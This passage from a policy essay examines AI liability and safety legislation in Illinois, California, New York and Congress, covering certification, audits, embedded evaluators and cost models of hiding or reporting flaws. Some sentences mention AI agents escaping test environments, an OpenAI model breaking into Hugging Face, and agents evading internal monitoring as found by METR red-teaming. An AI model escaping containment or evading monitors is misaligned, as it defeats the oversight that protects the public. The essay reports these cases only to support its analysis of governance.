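The bill's evidence requirements also had gaps. A developer would not have to publish anything about a new model if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between that model's capabilities or risks and those of one it had already evaluated. A developer that examined the new model less closely would foresee fewer differences, although a court could decide that a reasonable developer would have looked harder. A developer could also satisfy the bill by complying with a similar law in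 another state. California already had such a law, so a developer might have gained immunity in Illinois by publishing documents it had to publish anyway.

The Illinois Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Within a week, legislators passed a different AI safety bill, SB 315, which requires audits and offers no immunity. SB 3444 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, unless it passes before then.

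### Private certification

A developer that writes and publishes its own safety documents is assessing itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that several private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, assess developers instead. Participation would be voluntary, and participating developers that met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models.

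Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, because he expects any AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year and researchers do not fully understand how the models work. He wants private bodies to compete and try different standards, because nobody yet knows which approach is best. These bodies would assess each AI developer as a whole, because developers change models almost every week and a certificate for one version could soon be out of date.

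Ball's rule covers less than SB 3444 did in one respect. A developer would still be liable if its model escaped from a test environment and attacked another company by itself, because no customer would have misused it. But the parties would argue over what counts as misuse. OpenAI already blames Adam Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, and under Ball's rule, whether his parents have a claim at all could depend on that argument.

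Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers, so it had an interest in making certificates valuable.

The bill's March 2025 version gave much broader protection than Ball had proposed. If a certified AI system injured someone, the victim could recover damages from its developer, or from a company using it, only if that defendant's misconduct was intentional. The committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system and put cars that used it on public roads anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

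The committee expected companies to respond by not examining certified systems, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless it found evidence to the contrary, and companies using the system would get no protection. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0 (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

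The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves out even the presumption. It gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

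This clause probably changes little because, as the Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out, courts could already consider whether a developer followed good independent standards. With the clause, a developer may not have to argue over whether a jury can hear about its audit, but the clause does not specify how much weight the jury should give a good or bad result. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors.

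### Lenient certifiers, narrow tests and lost claims

Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, so certifiers could win business by being lenient. The Judiciary Committee warned of this race to the bottom, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against it. The final California law bars auditors from accepting payment that depends on their findings, and the state can end an auditor's designation for conflicts of interest or false statements. But an auditor that fails many developers may still lose customers the following year. An insurer that certifies its own customers has more reason to be strict, because it pays for accidents it failed to anticipate.

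A certificate also gives developers a reason to improve whatever the test measures. Suppose a certifier tests purchasing agents on 500 simulated orders, and a developer trains its agent on similar ones. The agent's error rate falls from 4% to 0.5% in the test. In real offices, where the orders are more varied, it falls only from 4% to 3%, so the test overstates the improvement.

A certification test would miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, even if the certifier changed it often and kept its contents secret. The committee doubted that any certification could anticipate every risk of a complex AI system. A developer that becomes immune by passing the test also has little financial reason to look for risks the test doesn't cover.

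Victims would bear the losses from these mistakes. Three California advocacy groups gave the example of a certified AI system in an armed drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. Under the March 2025 version, the developer would owe the passengers' families nothing unless it had intended to cause the crash.

Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep the standards up to date. They also expected clear rules to increase public trust. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, and the technology association TechNet preferred established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Businesses that might have gained the bill's protection therefore opposed it, as did lawyers for the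 people they might injure.

### Requiring evidence without offering immunity

California, New York and Illinois have chosen to require safety evidence from the largest developers without changing liability. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

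Illinois SB 315 covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans. From 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required something similar, but legislators dropped the clause.

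According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the auditor in an Illinois audit can see all the material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. State officials can read the whole report, while the public gets a summary.

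These laws limit a company's ability to avoid learning about flaws in its products. In the earlier example of a product with a 20% chance of containing a $100 million flaw, a company saved money by skipping a $5 million test if victims would struggle to prove what had injured them. If the law requires the test, the company can no longer skip it to save money.

A company that is forced to test may still choose not to make the repair. The repair in that example cost $60 million, so it saves the company money only if victims have more than a 60% chance of winning. Publishing the test result can raise that chance, because victims then know what to look for and the company cannot deny that it knew.

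Developers also keep some control over what they learn because they write their own frameworks. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every promised test and still learn nothing about a danger the framework left out. Penalties are also small. The Paypers puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, far less than the cost of delaying a major model.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that none of the three laws lets private individuals sue over a violation. But someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence and quote the developer's published framework. If the developer promised to test every model for attempts to escape and then skipped the test, the promise would help show what reasonable care required.

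OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after its model broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers may support such rules for commercial reasons as well as out of concern about safety. If every large competitor has to pay for an audit, none can undercut the others by avoiding one.

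### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would introduce audits nationwide. Under the draft they released in June, a federal centre would license auditors, and large frontier developers would have to hire one of them twice a year. The centre could refer problems to the attorney general.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the bill requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Anthropic had taken a stronger position in June, when it suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators and its chief executive, Dario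 Amodei, compared the regulation he wanted to aircraft regulation.

The main provisions Hashim describes in the two bills concern evaluators, dangerous models and state laws, not protection from damages. The FRONTIER Act does not seem meant to settle liability, since Trahan has put her liability proposals in a separate draft, the CLAIM Act.

Either bill could still affect liability indirectly. Both would override state laws that specifically govern frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If a state made frontier developers strictly liable, a developer might argue that federal law had overridden that rule. The argument would be weaker against ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone. Victims could also lose evidence if Congress replaced the Illinois audits with less demanding ones.

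Anthropic's draft restricts state courts further by barring them from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A court might therefore order a developer to pay for past injuries but be unable to stop it from running the model that caused them. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state law was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

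### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders gather evidence, without waiting for these laws. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

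OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a publication.

METR's early reports suggest that access of this kind can produce evidence a company would not choose to advertise. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up, so readers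 could not check that evidence.

An earlier test at OpenAI led the company to extend its monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reported several ways an internal agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. It also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. If an agent had caused harm before the change, the victim could have cited METR's findings to argue that OpenAI was careless, but in a later case OpenAI could cite its response to those findings in its defense.

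These agreements give the companies no immunity, because a contract with an evaluator cannot take away the legal claims of people who are not party to it. A jury may give little weight to a favourable report if the developer has redacted the evidence behind it, and a plaintiff can ask the judge to order the developer to hand that evidence over. In its June proposal, Anthropic wanted evaluators to comment publicly on whether a developer's redactions were appropriate. This would help readers judge a heavily redacted report, though they would still have to trust the evaluator.

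### A flaw discovered after certification

Suppose a developer passes every test and sells an agent that businesses run on their own computers. Six months later, the developer finds a serious flaw that will cause $200 million of harm if left alone. A repair would cost the developer $30 million, but its customers must install it, so the developer has to report the flaw to them. Even then, the flaw will cause $20 million of harm before they have all installed the repair.

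If the developer hides the flaw, the victims have a 50% chance of obtaining its internal records and winning. Without the records, they have a 20% chance of winning under ordinary negligence law, so their overall chance is 60%. If the developer reports the flaw, the example assumes that the remaining victims always win unless the developer has immunity. This assumption is harsh on the developer, since a prompt report might persuade a jury that it took care.

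| Rule | Expected cost of hiding the flaw | Expected cost of reporting and repairing it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $120 million | $50 million | Report |
| Full immunity | $0 | $30 million | Hide |
| Immunity that the developer loses by hiding a known flaw | $100 million | $30 million | Report |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | $100 million | $50 million | Report |
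| Damages capped at $50 million | $30 million | $50 million | Hide |

If the developer has full immunity, liability gives it no financial reason to repair the flaw, let alone report it. Fear of losing customers might give it a reason to repair the flaw, but could also persuade it to stay silent.

A presumption of care works much better in this example. Victims who have no evidence lose, but the presumption does not protect a developer whose own records show that it knew about the flaw and did nothing. Reporting remains cheaper as long as victims have more than a 25% chance of obtaining those records. But the presumption could reduce that chance, because lawyers may be less willing to take a case in which the court presumes that the developer took care.

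A $50 million cap makes hiding the flaw cheaper than reporting it, but a cap above about $83 million would make reporting cheaper. A legislature could also withdraw a low cap from any developer that concealed a known flaw. Hiding the flaw would then cost the developer an average of $105 million, because the cap would apply only if the victims never obtained its records.

If the developer could repair the agent remotely, it might do so without telling anyone. Under ordinary negligence, a secret repair would cost it $42 million on average, $8 million less than a public one. Under the presumption, the secret repair would cost $40 million. Only the immunity that depends on reporting makes a public repair cheaper than a secret one, at $30 million compared with $40 million. Under that immunity, however, people injured before the repair receive nothing from the developer.

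The RISE Act comes closest to this kind of immunity, but its 30-day period would let a developer fix a flaw quickly before it had to tell anyone. The Act also requires developers to report only what they have discovered. If the developer in the example had stopped examining its agent after certification, it would have found no flaw to hide. It would have expected to pay nothing under either kind of immunity, or under the presumption if victims could find no other evidence of carelessness.

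A legislature could close this gap by making continued testing a condition of the protection and having an outside auditor check that the developer does it. The annual audits in Illinois could provide some evidence of this testing from 2028, if developers' frameworks commit them to keep testing models after release.
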